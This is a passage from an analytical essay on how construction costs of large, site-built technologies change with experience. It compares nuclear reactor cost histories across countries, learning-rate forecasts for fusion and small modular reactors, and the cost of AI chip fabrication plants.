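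Atouife and Jenkins applied this division to electrolyzers. They separated the stack, the factory-made core that splits water, from supporting equipment (such as compressors and tanks) and from engineering and construction. They assumed a learning rate of 20% for the stack and 10% for everything else, which makes up most of a project's cost. The results show how much cost reductions depend on where the learning happens, but they are not evidence that site work improves more slowly, because the rates were assumed.

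If learning is global, every country benefits from projects anywhere, but if it is local, each region has to gain its own experience. Suppose the United States wants to bring the cost of everything in an electrolyzer project except the stack down to $1,000 per kilowatt. With global learning, that would take about 189 gigawatts of electrolyzers worldwide, roughly twice the 2030 total in the forecast that Atouife and Jenkins use. With local learning, the United States would need 54 gigawatts of its own, but it would have only 10 by 2030 under the same forecast. American projects would then cost about $215 more per kilowatt by 2030 than they would with global learning. The difference would be negligible in China, where these costs are already low.

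Companies can move some of this work into the factory. Some suppliers already sell the stack and its supporting equipment as one standard package, so improvements can reach buyers in every country. Permits and construction are harder to standardize, and a country that builds few plants may keep paying more for both even when it buys the same equipment as other countries.

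## Nuclear power: did reactor size or regulation drive costs up?

Nuclear plants require far more site work than solar farms, and their costs rose in most countries that built many of them. They also strongly influence comparisons across technologies. Their rising costs support the idea that lumpy technologies learn slowly if reactors became expensive because they are large, but are much weaker evidence about size if the main cause was a change in safety rules in the 1970s.

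### Four explanations

| Explanation | How it would raise costs | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Large, custom-built units | Bigger reactors are more complex, and crews build them on site | Cost per kilowatt rises as reactors grow, in every country |
| Changing safety rules | Builders have to redesign the plant and redo finished work | Costs jump when rules change, especially at half-built plants, and stay flat where rules are stable |
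| Loss of standard designs | Each new design brings new mistakes | Costs hold steady or fall within a design and jump at each switch |
| Falling site productivity | Crews need more hours to install the same steel and concrete | Costs rise even if a reactor's design and size stay the same |

Most of the evidence is on overnight construction costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in one night. The figures below also exclude general inflation.

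### United States

American overnight costs per kilowatt rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). The exact multiple depends on which plants one compares, because costs varied widely even among reactors completed in the same year. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) reports a range of about €2,000 to €6,250 per kilowatt for those completed in 1986.

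Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, fitted a learning rate of −115% to 107 American plants, meaning that the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Wages, rules and reactor designs were changing in the same years, so this best-known example of negative learning does not show that practice made builders worse.

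An average across all plants could also hide falling costs within particular designs. Cost guidelines for new reactors include such declines. Under one international set, costs should fall by 6% with each doubling of capacity once a design has passed 8 gigawatts. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose in all four American designs that had passed that mark, and that the first plant was the cheapest in three of them.

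Repeating a reactor model was therefore not enough to lower costs. But plants built around the same standard reactor could still be quite different. Several engineering firms managed projects in the United States, and a firm new to a model may have had to learn much of what another firm already knew.

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared government cost estimates for a plant with the same Westinghouse reactor model in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, accounted for 72% of the increase. The rest came from the equipment, materials and labor that went directly into the plant. Because the reactor model stayed the same, neither a larger unit nor a new model can explain the rise.

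Changing rules could explain much of the rise in costs, because engineers and supervisors had to show that the work met each new requirement. A 1988 government report listed new codes and standards among the causes, but it also listed rework where parts of the plant interfered with each other, designs that were not ready when construction began, and low morale.

Workers also installed less per hour. Over the same period, productivity on the containment building (the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor) fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. Productivity also fell across American construction generally, but five to six times more slowly. The sharpest drop at nuclear sites came between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Interviews with skilled workers suggested that 75% of their scheduled hours were unproductive, mostly because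 of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and conflicts between crews. These are largely management failures, though frequent redesigns would make them harder to avoid.

The timing of the Three Mile Island accident fits the explanation that regulation drove costs up, but the industry was already in trouble. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) note in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that 40% of American nuclear cancellations came before the accident. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time, still took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

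### What the 30% figure covers

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the 1976–2017 increase in the containment building's direct costs to safety regulation. This figure includes only interference with work on site, such as inspections and quality checks that slowed crews down. It is not regulation's share of the whole rise in American nuclear construction costs.

The containment building's direct costs were 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. Regulation's share for the whole plant could be lower than for this building, because the containment building is the largest structure that must meet nuclear safety standards and is probably inspected more than most. It could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out indirect costs, which include much of the engineering and supervision that new rules require.

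Even for the containment building, safety rules may account for more than 30% of the cost increase. Another 30% or so came from research and development, which included a major redesign. Westinghouse's newer reactor, the AP1000, relies on natural air flow to cool the containment building in an emergency. To let the air through, engineers separated the steel shell from the concrete around it, and the shell ended up five times as thick. They wanted the plant to be simpler and easier to build as well as safer, so nobody can say how much of the redesign's cost is due to safety rules. If safety rules caused all of the research and development share, they would account for about 60% of the increase. Regulation may also have indirectly caused some of the remaining 40%, which came from problems such as poor morale and missing tools.

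The AP1000 also suggests that modularity does not guarantee faster construction. Its builders used prefabricated steel modules to save labor on site, but the modules still needed welding, piping, cabling and extra quality checks. At the two American projects that used the design, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than the rates in industry guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

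### France

France is a better test of the effect of reactor size because it avoided many of America's problems. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches, managed their construction itself and worked under stable rules. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF during much of the expansion, recalled that when engineers had a clever idea, he told them that "right now, we change nothing" and that they should save it for the next series.

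Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, lists six series of reactors:

| Series | Capacity of each reactor | Number of reactors | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 megawatts | 6 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 900 megawatts | 18 | 65 months |
| CP2 | 900 megawatts | 10 | 67 months |
| P4 | 1,300 megawatts | 8 | 78 months |
| P'4 | 1,300 megawatts | 12 | 90 months |
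| N4 | 1,500 megawatts | 4 | 126 months |

Grubler estimated that the last reactors in the French program cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first. France had not published the cost of individual reactors, so Grubler divided the program's construction spending in each year among the reactors under way, using an assumption about how spending on a reactor rises and falls during construction. Different versions of the calculation gave increases between threefold and 4.2-fold.

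Because French reactor costs rose even under favorable conditions, Grubler concluded that negative learning, in which costs rise with experience, was a real risk for any technology so large and complex. EDF had moved to 1,300-megawatt reactors to save money, but more complicated sites, longer construction and technical fixes cost more than the larger size saved. Grubler also blamed the decision to replace a proven Westinghouse design with a French one. Another likely cause was the slowdown in orders after 1981, when France had more capacity than it needed and stretched out the remaining projects to keep its suppliers in work. Grubler thought safety improvements had contributed little.

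Better data later made the increase look smaller. In 2012 the French Court of Auditors published EDF's construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used these figures and found that costs rose only about 1.5-fold from the first reactor to the last. As EDF built more reactors of the same type, their cost fell. Larger reactors cost more, as did those that scored better on safety, which suggests that safety mattered more than Grubler thought.

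Grubler and two colleagues objected that the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs. Including these costs would raise the program's overnight cost by 14%, but it would change the trend only if they fell more heavily on early or late reactors. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel added the engineering costs, using figures from EDF. In their data, costs rose about 2.4-fold, from €920 per kilowatt for a pair of reactors finished in 1980 to €2,200 for a pair finished in 2000. The 1980 pair were not the first French reactors, so this increase is not directly comparable with the other two estimates. The increase was probably closer to twofold than to 3.5-fold, and all three estimates are far below the increase in the United States.

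### Did larger reactors cost more because they were larger?

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that a 1% increase in a French reactor's size went with a 1.31% increase in cost. Whether this means total cost or cost per kilowatt, larger reactors cost more per kilowatt, contrary to the 0.6 rule. But Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel combined French and American data and found instead that a reactor with 10% more capacity cost about 5% less per kilowatt, even after they allowed for its longer construction time. This implies a scale exponent of about 0.47, within the 0.4 to 0.6 range that engineering studies give for nuclear plants.

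The studies probably disagree because each increase in reactor size in France came with a new design. With only French data, it is nearly impossible to tell whether costs rose because the reactors were larger or because their designs were unfamiliar. American utilities ordered reactors of many sizes in the same years, which makes the effects easier to separate. French construction times suggest that size was not the only cause. The average rose from 78 to 90 months between the P4 and P'4 series, although both had 1,300-megawatt reactors.

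Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also found that experience lowered costs only when the same firm built the same model again. They put the saving on the second reactor at 12.4%, but their formula implies about 8% for each doubling of experience. Experience with other models made construction take longer. The need for the same firm could explain why costs held steady within French designs but rose within American ones, since EDF managed all the French projects, while the American ones were split among several firms.

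### South Korea and the dispute over seven countries

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) argued that other researchers had relied too heavily on data from the United States and France. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. Because cost trends varied so much between countries and periods, they concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive.

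South Korea is their best example. Costs there fell by half between its first reactor, begun in 1971, and its most recent ones. The country started with large foreign designs instead of developing its own, and a single utility came to design, build, own and operate every plant.

Two groups of critics questioned the Korean figures, which came from the utility and which no independent auditor had checked. In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues found that the number of Korean reactors varied between 24 and 28 in different parts of the paper they were criticizing. Only 24 were operating in 2014, so some of the costs may have been estimates for unfinished plants. Gilbert and colleagues also noted that recent Korean reactors cost about $2,000 per kilowatt, while most reactors begun worldwide in the 1970s cost $1,000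 to $2,000. Korea's costs may therefore have started high and fallen to what other countries had once paid.

Koomey and colleagues argued that Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had clearly fallen in the modern era. Most of the earlier declines came from small demonstration reactors and from American plants sold at a fixed price in the mid-1960s, which are a poor guide to the cost of later plants. Koomey and colleagues count India among the countries with rising costs, while the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, which shares an author with the seven-country study, lists it among those with stable or falling costs.

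Both groups also objected to leaving out interest. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest rose from about 35% of the total cost for American plants begun in the mid-1960s to about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. That change would make a plant 86% more expensive even if its overnight cost stayed the same. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that financing conditions differ so much between countries and periods that including interest would hide the trend in construction costs.

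Overnight cost excludes interest during construction, which makes it the better measure of whether builders are learning, because interest rates have little to do with reactors. But it also leaves out much of the cost of delay, which a utility has to include when deciding whether to order a reactor. Long construction is one of the main disadvantages of a large, site-built unit.

Construction times are more reliable than costs, because the International Atomic Energy Agency records when each project starts and finishes. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel give the averages for six countries:

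| Country | Average construction time | Average reactor size |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.1 years | 919 megawatts |
| South Korea | 4.9 years | 895 megawatts |
| France | 6.5 years | 1,083 megawatts |
| Canada | 7.1 years | 687 megawatts |
| United Kingdom | 8.6 years | 645 megawatts |
| United States | 9.3 years | 972 megawatts |

British reactors were the smallest but took about twice as long to build as Japanese ones. Size seems to matter within countries, where a reactor with 10% more capacity took about 3% longer to build, but the differences between countries are much larger. Standardization does not fully explain these differences either, since the British concentrated on fewer models at a time than any other country in the table.

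### China

China has built far more reactors than any other country in the past two decades. It had 58 in operation in 2024 and has more than 30 under construction. Spending on nuclear construction reached a record 161 billion yuan ($23.6 billion) in 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s Nuclear Power Investment Hits Record in 2025* (2026).

Liu and colleagues found that China's overnight cost per kilowatt halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly flat since. Reactors there usually take five to six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States. They attribute this to stable rules, coordinated designs, state support and, above all, domestic suppliers. China first imported whole reactors, then began making simple parts itself, and eventually complex ones. Some Chinese components, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones.

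Replacing imported parts with domestic ones could explain why costs fell and then stopped falling. Each replacement saves money once, and little remains to replace after Chinese companies make nearly everything. Continued learning would have kept lowering costs, but in the talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu reported little sign of it. One of China's two main older models had no statistically significant learning rate. The other got cheaper, but its builders were also using more domestic parts and putting more reactors on each site.

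Construction times show a similar pattern. Firms became faster at building concrete structures, where the work is much the same for every reactor, but slower at installing equipment, which differs between models and has become more complicated. The second reactor on a site was built no faster than the first. Liu found no relationship between size and cost either, but most Chinese reactors are close to 1 gigawatt, so the data are a weak test of whether size affects cost.

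No independent auditor has checked the Chinese costs. Liu collected total investment figures from news reports, yearbooks and environmental filings, then removed interest at an assumed rate of 3.5%. An error of one percentage point in that rate would change the overnight cost of a six-year project by only about 3%, so it could not have produced the halving. The total investment figures are a bigger concern because many come from the state-owned companies that build the plants.

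The low costs also seem to depend on where the reactor is built. A Chinese design that costs about $2 per watt in China costs twice as much in Pakistan, the only country China has exported it to. Toke, in *Why nuclear power plant are so expensive, especially in the West*, attributes low costs in countries such as China to low wages and expects them to rise as wages do. But Chinese wages rose severalfold over the two decades when reactor costs stayed flat. Either labor is a fairly small part of the cost or builders found savings that offset the higher wages.

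### How the explanations fare

| Explanation | United States | France | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger units | Weak: costs rose for a reactor model of constant size | Unclear: each larger size was also a new design | Weak: costs fell with large reactors | Weak: costs fell, then stayed flat, with large reactors |
| Changing safety rules | Strong, especially after 1979 | Weak: costs rose under stable rules | Consistent | Consistent |
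| Loss of standard designs | Partial: costs also rose within reactor models | Strong: most of the rise came with new designs | Consistent | Consistent: the first units of new designs cost more |
| Falling site productivity | Strong, from direct measurements | Plausible, since construction times doubled | Consistent with short construction times | Mixed: faster structures, slower installation |

No single explanation fits all four countries. Changing rules fit the American record best but explain little of the rise in French costs, which new designs explain better. China also switched designs after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, adopting reactors with more safety features, and the first ones took longer to build and cost more. Taishan, a plant with a French design, went about 70% over its initial budget.

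Growth in reactor size is the weakest explanation for rising costs. The best evidence for it comes from France, where the effect of size is hard to separate from that of new designs, and the combined French and American data suggest the opposite. Even if making reactors larger did not itself raise costs, their large size may have made every other problem more expensive.

### Why a rule change costs more on a large reactor

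If a regulator changes the rules for solar panels, the factory can change the next batch. The panels already on the production line are a few days' output. A rule change for reactors can affect every plant under construction, and crews may have to tear out finished work to comply.

Delays make further delays more likely, because a plant that takes longer to build meets more rule changes. Suppose a reactor would take six years to build under constant rules, the rules change every five years on average, and each change adds two years of rework. If T is the total construction time, the reactor meets T/5 changes on average, so

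T = 6 + 2 · (T/5), which gives T = 10 years

On average, only 1.2 changes occur in the first six years, and they add 2.4 years of rework. Changes that occur during the rework add the other 1.6 years. If a product took one month to make, a change would affect only about one in 60 units.

Interest makes delays more expensive. At an interest rate of 8%, with spending spread evenly over construction, interest adds about 27% to the cost of a six-year project and 51% to that of a ten-year one. At the 3.5% that Liu assumed for China's state-owned companies, it adds only about 10% to a project of five and a half years. Nye, in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, counts cheap capital among the main supports of China's expansion, although cheap capital does not affect overnight costs, which exclude interest.

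A rule change can also undo standardization. If it arrives when one of two plants with the same design is nearly complete and the other has only its foundations, their builders will comply in different ways, and the designs will diverge. Supervisors then have to manage each plant separately, and crews can apply less of what they learned on the first plant to the second. New rules could therefore have caused much of the drop in productivity and the loss of standard designs in the United States.

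Asking whether size or regulation raised costs is therefore somewhat misleading, because each increases the cost of the other. Stable rules would help a large reactor more than a small product. Unstable rules would harm smaller reactors less only if those reactors were also much quicker to build, and the British record suggests that being smaller does not guarantee this.

### What China's flat costs imply

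If the Chinese figures are roughly right, a lumpy technology does not have to become more expensive as a country builds more of it. But nuclear power in China has not become steadily cheaper the way solar panels have. China had nine reactors in operation in 2005 and 58 in 2024, or about 2.7 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, similar to that of solar panels, the cost per kilowatt would have fallen by about 45%.

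Flat costs may hide some progress, since newer Chinese reactors have more safety features and the workers who build them earn more. When the same firm repeats a model, costs fall by about 8% per doubling, which suggests what nuclear power might achieve under good conditions. Sweerts and colleagues' line, fitted across 41 energy technologies, predicts a similar rate of 9% or 10% for a one-gigawatt unit. Large unit size may therefore help explain why reactor costs would fall more slowly with experience than solar panel costs even under good conditions, but not why American reactor costs rose tenfold.

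## Forecasts for technologies not yet mass-produced: small reactors and fusion

Large reactors have a cost history, but only a handful of small modern fission reactors supply electricity, and no company has built a commercial fusion plant, which would produce energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Forecasters therefore have to estimate learning rates for small reactors and fusion from other evidence. One approach is to classify the technology and look at how quickly similar ones became cheaper.

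### Estimating a learning rate from characteristics

The method has four steps:

1. Ask specialists to rate the new technology's unit size, design complexity and need for customization.
2. Find existing technologies with similar ratings and look up their learning rates.
3. Use the range of those rates as the forecast.
4. Apply it to an estimate of what the first unit will cost.

Tang, Noll, Panda and Schmidt applied this approach to fusion in a 2026 paper in *Nature Energy*. Schmidt also helped create the grid that sorts low-carbon technologies by complexity and customization. The team interviewed experts, scored fusion plants on the three characteristics, and estimated a learning rate of 2% to 8%. Earlier studies had usually assumed 8% to 20%. The IET, a British engineering institution, quotes a statement by Tang calling the result the first evidence-backed range for fusion.

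A low range makes sense because most fusion designs are large and complicated. Two of the main types, tokamaks and stellarators, confine hot gas with powerful magnets, and a stellarator's magnets have very complex shapes. A laser plant would have to compress 10 to 20 small fuel pellets a second.

Future costs depend heavily on which of the two ranges applies. In *Too cheap to meter?*, Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) collected cost estimates from 56 fusion studies. The average estimate for a first magnetic fusion plant was $12,592 per kilowatt in 2018 dollars. The table starts from that figure and uses Böhnlein and colleagues' assumptions about financing and operation to calculate the cost of electricity. (Böhnlein and colleagues say that Tang and colleagues found a range of 8% to 20% feasible, but Tang and colleagues consider that range too high.)

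| Learning rate | Construction cost of the 10th plant, per kilowatt | Cost of its electricity, per megawatt-hour | Construction cost of the 10,000th plant, per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $11,800 | $206 | $9,600 |
| 8% | $9,500 | $173 | $4,200 |
| 20% | $6,000 | $120 | $650 |

Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, cite MIT studies in which fusion could supply a large share of the world's electricity if it cost a few thousand dollars per kilowatt and the world had strict climate policies. At a 20% learning rate, the cost would reach $4,000 per kilowatt after about 35 plants. At 8%, it would take about 14,000 plants, and someone would have to pay for thousands of expensive ones first. At 2%, learning alone would never bring the cost that low.

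### What earlier cost studies implied

Forecasts in the studies that Böhnlein and colleagues collected, published between 1975 and 2024, were much more optimistic. On average, they put the cost of the tenth magnetic fusion plant at $6,086 per kilowatt, less than half that of the first. The team randomly drew 10,000 pairs of first-plant and tenth-plant costs and calculated the learning rate each pair implied. The average was 19.5% for magnetic fusion, 30% for laser fusion and 20.7% for magneto-inertial fusion, which combines magnets with compression.

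The last two rates depend heavily on a guess. No study gave the cost of a first laser or magneto-inertial plant, so Böhnlein and colleagues took the magnetic figure and added 30% for laser fusion and 50% for magneto-inertial fusion, because these technologies are less mature. Without these additions, the implied learning rates would be about 24% and 10%. The later fall in cost for magnetic fusion looks steeper because its first-plant estimates include two unusually expensive projects, ITER, an international experiment under construction in France, and a planned Chinese test reactor.

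Even so, the nearly 20% estimated for magnetic fusion is far above what builders of large fission reactors have achieved. Böhnlein and colleagues conclude that the rates are infeasible and probably reflect optimism among the experts who estimated them. That seems likely, but nobody has built the plants, so the estimates can't yet be checked against results.

Industry reports that Woodruff and colleagues review also forecast a large drop in electricity costs. They give a range of $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour for the first commercial plants and describe $60 to $100 as plausible only after much learning. If costs followed Wright's law, a fall from the midpoint of the first range to that of the second would take about 11 plants at a 20% learning rate and nearly 700 at 8%.

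### The developers' case

Fusion companies plan to build that many. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Scaling from research to reality* describes growth from one plant to 10,000 in two decades, each of about 400 megawatts. About 3,700 power plants of at least that size exist today. The company argues that it will learn to work faster and more cheaply as it makes more equipment, and notes that Tesla once doubled its car production in a year and that American aircraft production grew even faster during World War II.

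These examples show that factories can expand very quickly, but not that power plants would get cheaper as fast as cars. Going from one plant to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, which would cut construction costs by 24% to 67% at the learning rates Tang and colleagues consider realistic. Fast growth could therefore make fusion much cheaper even with slow learning, but only if customers kept buying while it was expensive.

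A better argument for the developers is that parts of a fusion plant might have higher learning rates than the whole. Woodruff and colleagues mention reports that forecast savings from high-temperature superconductors, which are used in some of the newest magnets, because similar advanced materials have had high learning rates. Dering, Wimmers and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus*, found that private companies increasingly specialize in components such as magnets and lasers, which they could sell before any fusion plant works. Sales to other industries would give these components extra doublings of cumulative production, as the chip industry's demand for silicon did for solar panels.

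Woodruff and colleagues note that buildings, construction management and interest can account for most of a fusion plant's cost. Suppose magnets make up a fifth of the cost and have a 20% learning rate, while everything else has a 5% rate. The tenth plant would then be 23% cheaper than the first, an overall learning rate of about 8%. Having many magnets in each plant does not help much. If each plant needs 18, cumulative magnet production rises from 18 after the first plant to 180 after the tenth, which is 3.3 doublings, the same as going from one plant to ten.

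A single range for fusion also leaves out differences between designs. Field-reversed configurations, for example, are compact machines in which the hot gas generates much of its own magnetic field, so they don't need all of a tokamak's magnets. A small, simple version that factories could make whole would score much better than a large tokamak on all three characteristics, so the same method would give it a higher learning rate. However, these designs are less developed, and Böhnlein and colleagues found only two cost estimates for a tenth magneto-inertial plant.

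### Small reactors: what shrinking gives up

Small modular reactors are a more direct test of whether shrinking a lumpy technology helps. They produce up to about 300 megawatts, and their developers plan to make large sections in factories and assemble them on site. Factory crews can repeat the same task in one place, whereas site crews often wait for tools, materials and one another. Smaller reactors may also allow simpler designs. GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, for example, relies on natural circulation instead of pumps to move cooling water through its core.

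In exchange, the buyer gives up unit scale economies. Engineering studies put the scale exponent for nuclear plants at 0.4 to 0.6. If that holds below the 400 megawatts where those studies stop, a 300-megawatt reactor costs 74% to 130% more per kilowatt than a 1,200-megawatt one. The number of small reactors it takes to close the gap depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate of the small reactor | First unit to match the large reactor (exponent 0.6) | First unit to match the large reactor (exponent 0.4) |
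|---|---|---|
| 8% | about the 100th | about the 1,000th |
| 10% | about the 38th | about the 240th |
| 20% | about the 6th | about the 13th |

The 8% rate is roughly what firms achieved when they built the same large reactor repeatedly, and 20% is close to the rate for solar panels. Sweerts and colleagues' line predicts about 10% for a 300-megawatt reactor, less than 1 percentage point above its prediction for a 1,200-megawatt one. A 300-megawatt reactor is about a million times as powerful as a solar panel, so unit size alone gives little reason to expect a learning rate like that of solar panels.

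A much higher learning rate would have to come from a simpler design or from less work at each site. Factory production could provide both, but some site work remains. At the Darlington site in Ontario, where Ontario Power Generation (OPG) is building the first BWRX-300, preparation began in 2022, and crews have installed a large foundation module 35 meters below ground. Licensing also remains, since the construction license OPG received in April 2025 covers only the first of four planned reactors.

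### Darlington and other early projects

In May 2025, Ontario approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for the four reactors, including C$7.7 billion for the first. That is about C$17,400 (US$12,500) per kilowatt for the whole project and C$25,700 (US$18,000) for the first unit. These are project budgets, not overnight costs, so they may include interest and inflation.

World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026) reports that OPG no longer expects to finish the first unit by October 2030 or within its budget, mainly because GE Vernova Hitachi is still working on the design. OPG expects to substantially complete a new cost and schedule estimate by mid-2027. The supplier agreed that design work was a factor but also cited procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks. Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule*,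 adds that several senior engineers have left and that the supplier is stretched across other projects, including one at Clinch River in Tennessee.

Unfinished designs also delayed American reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and making the reactor smaller did not prevent the same problem. Canada's energy minister called the delay normal for a first-of-a-kind project, which is reasonable because engineers have to complete most of the design only once. The delay is therefore better evidence about the starting cost than about the learning rate.

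The original budget implicitly forecasts a learning rate between 19% and 20%, excluding the C$1.6 billion of infrastructure that all four units will share. Joule Post's *SMR Power Costs US$0.13 to US$0.19 per kWh* (2026) attributes the first unit's higher cost to that infrastructure, but without it the first unit still costs C$6.1 billion, while the other three average C$4.4 billion. If the first unit's cost includes design work that OPG will not have to pay for again, some of this drop is not learning in the usual sense.

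At a learning rate of 8%, the same first unit would bring the total to C$23.8 billion, C$2.9 billion over budget. Any increase in the first unit's cost that also affects later units would add to that. Joule Post estimates that electricity at the original budget would cost US$0.13 to US$0.19 per kilowatt-hour, about twice as much as from new solar or wind farms. That is slightly less than the US$0.14 to US$0.22 that the financial firm Lazard estimates for new large reactors.

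Other countries' first small reactors have also been slow or expensive. In the United States, a group of western utilities and the developer NuScale canceled a six-reactor project in 2023 after its expected cost reached $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. China's HTR-PM, a 210-megawatt plant with two gas-cooled reactors, took 11 years from the start of construction to commercial operation in 2023. Russia's floating plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, has two 35-megawatt reactors and took 13 years to reach commercial operation in 2020. Because each project was the first of its kind, they can't be used to estimate a learning rate, but they are further evidence that a smaller reactor is not necessarily quick to build.

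### Competing designs and lost doublings

These early reactors also have very little in common, so experience with one may not transfer well to the others. If companies build 64 reactors of a single design, the last comes six doublings after the first, but if they divide them equally among eight designs, each design gets only three doublings. At a 10% learning rate, the last reactor of each design would then cost 37% more than the 64th reactor of a single design. In general, dividing a market equally among k designs gives each one log₂(k) fewer doublings.

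Splitting the market among designs raises costs more when the learning rate is high. Dering and colleagues count more than 80 private fusion companies and four main types of design. If each type ended up with a quarter of the market, it would go through two fewer doublings of cumulative production than a single design with the whole market. Its latest plant would then cost 18% more at a learning rate of 8%, and 56% more at 20%. A forecast that applies a high learning rate to the total number of fusion plants therefore holds only if one design dominates or the designs share much of their learning.

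Different designs will probably share some components. The BWRX-300 uses an existing type of fuel, and different fusion designs could use the same turbines or superconductors. Competition also has benefits, because nobody knows yet which design is best, and choosing too early could leave the industry with a poor one. It makes sense to try several designs at first, then build most later plants to the one or two that work best.

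The BWRX-300 is more likely than most small reactors to be built repeatedly. nuclear-news' *Ottawa stands by Darlington small modular reactor amid delays and rising costs* (2026) lists proposals to build it in the United States, Britain and Poland. But regulators in each country could require design changes, and governments often want the work done locally. Ontario has arranged for 80% of Darlington's spending to go to companies in the province. If every buyer made a similar demand, manufacturers would have to spread production over several countries, which would weaken the case for one large factory.

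### How much confidence the method deserves

The main weakness of forecasting from a technology's characteristics is that it relies on the same few dozen technologies as the correlations behind it. A rate predicted from unit size alone has a margin of about 17 percentage points on either side. Adding scores for complexity and customization should narrow that range, but nobody has shown that they narrow it to the six points between 2% and 8%.

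Schmidt thinks the grid can be used to separate technologies with low learning rates from those with high ones, but not to distinguish rates a few points apart. By that standard, the fusion forecast is good evidence against assuming a 20% rate, but much weaker evidence about whether the rate will be 2% or 8%. The experts' ratings could also be biased, since specialists know the current designs in detail and may underestimate how much engineers will simplify them.

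The method also does not predict the cost of the first plant. If that cost is twice the estimate, every later plant will also cost twice its forecast at the same learning rate. Woodruff and colleagues describe how the British fusion program, STEP, tries to correct for this by looking at overruns in similarly novel projects, including fission plants, space missions and large scientific facilities. One such project, the American stellarator experiment NCSX, was canceled after its builders badly underestimated how hard it would be to manufacture the parts.

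Very few forecasts of this kind have reached their target dates. Researchers have tested a similar method, used to forecast direct air capture, against past data, but they already knew how the technologies in that data had turned out. Fusion will not provide a test soon. Banks (2026) reports in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* that about 70% of fusion firms still expect to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, while Dering and colleagues consider energy from fusion highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Even if firms meet that schedule, measuring a learning rate would require several plants of the same design.

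Darlington could provide an earlier test for small reactors. Excluding shared infrastructure and inflation, the fourth unit should cost about 36% less than the first if the learning rate is 20%, but only 15% less if it is 8%.

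## AI chips: small products from very expensive factories

Unlike small reactors and fusion plants, which have almost no production history, computer chips have been produced for decades and are among the fastest-improving products ever made. AI chips are hard to classify because the chip is granular but the factory that makes it, called a fab, is very lumpy. Fabs make millions of nearly identical chips, but a leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. If lumpy technologies improve slowly, it is puzzling that chips, which depend on fabs, have improved so fast.

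### What a leading fab costs

Fabs print circuits on silicon wafers 300 millimeters across, which are later cut into pieces called dies. Chipmakers name each generation of the process after a length, such as 3 or 2 nanometers, although the names no longer match the size of any feature. The consulting firm IBS estimates that a fab able to process 50,000 wafers a month would cost $28 billion for the 2-nanometer generation, $8 billion more than for the 3-nanometer one, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*.

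TSMC, the Taiwanese company with roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, has announced spending on a similar scale. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company committed another $100 billion to Arizona for "four or more" fabs, some of them for packaging, an average of at most $25 billion each.

Some published figures are much lower, mainly because "fab" can mean one building or a whole site. Longport estimates that a single 2-nanometer fab in Taiwan costs $8 billion to $10 billion. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025) puts the combined output of four such fabs at 60,000 wafers a month, or 15,000 each. Each wafer of monthly capacity therefore costs $530,000 to $670,000, close to the $560,000 that IBS's estimate implies.

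C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told Focus Taiwan and other media that a chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to reach mass production. Including process development, a new generation takes five to seven years. Location affects construction costs, as it does for nuclear plants. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) reports that construction costs four to five times as much in the United States. The difference is probably larger for the buildings than for the machines inside, which TSMC buys from the same suppliers wherever it builds.

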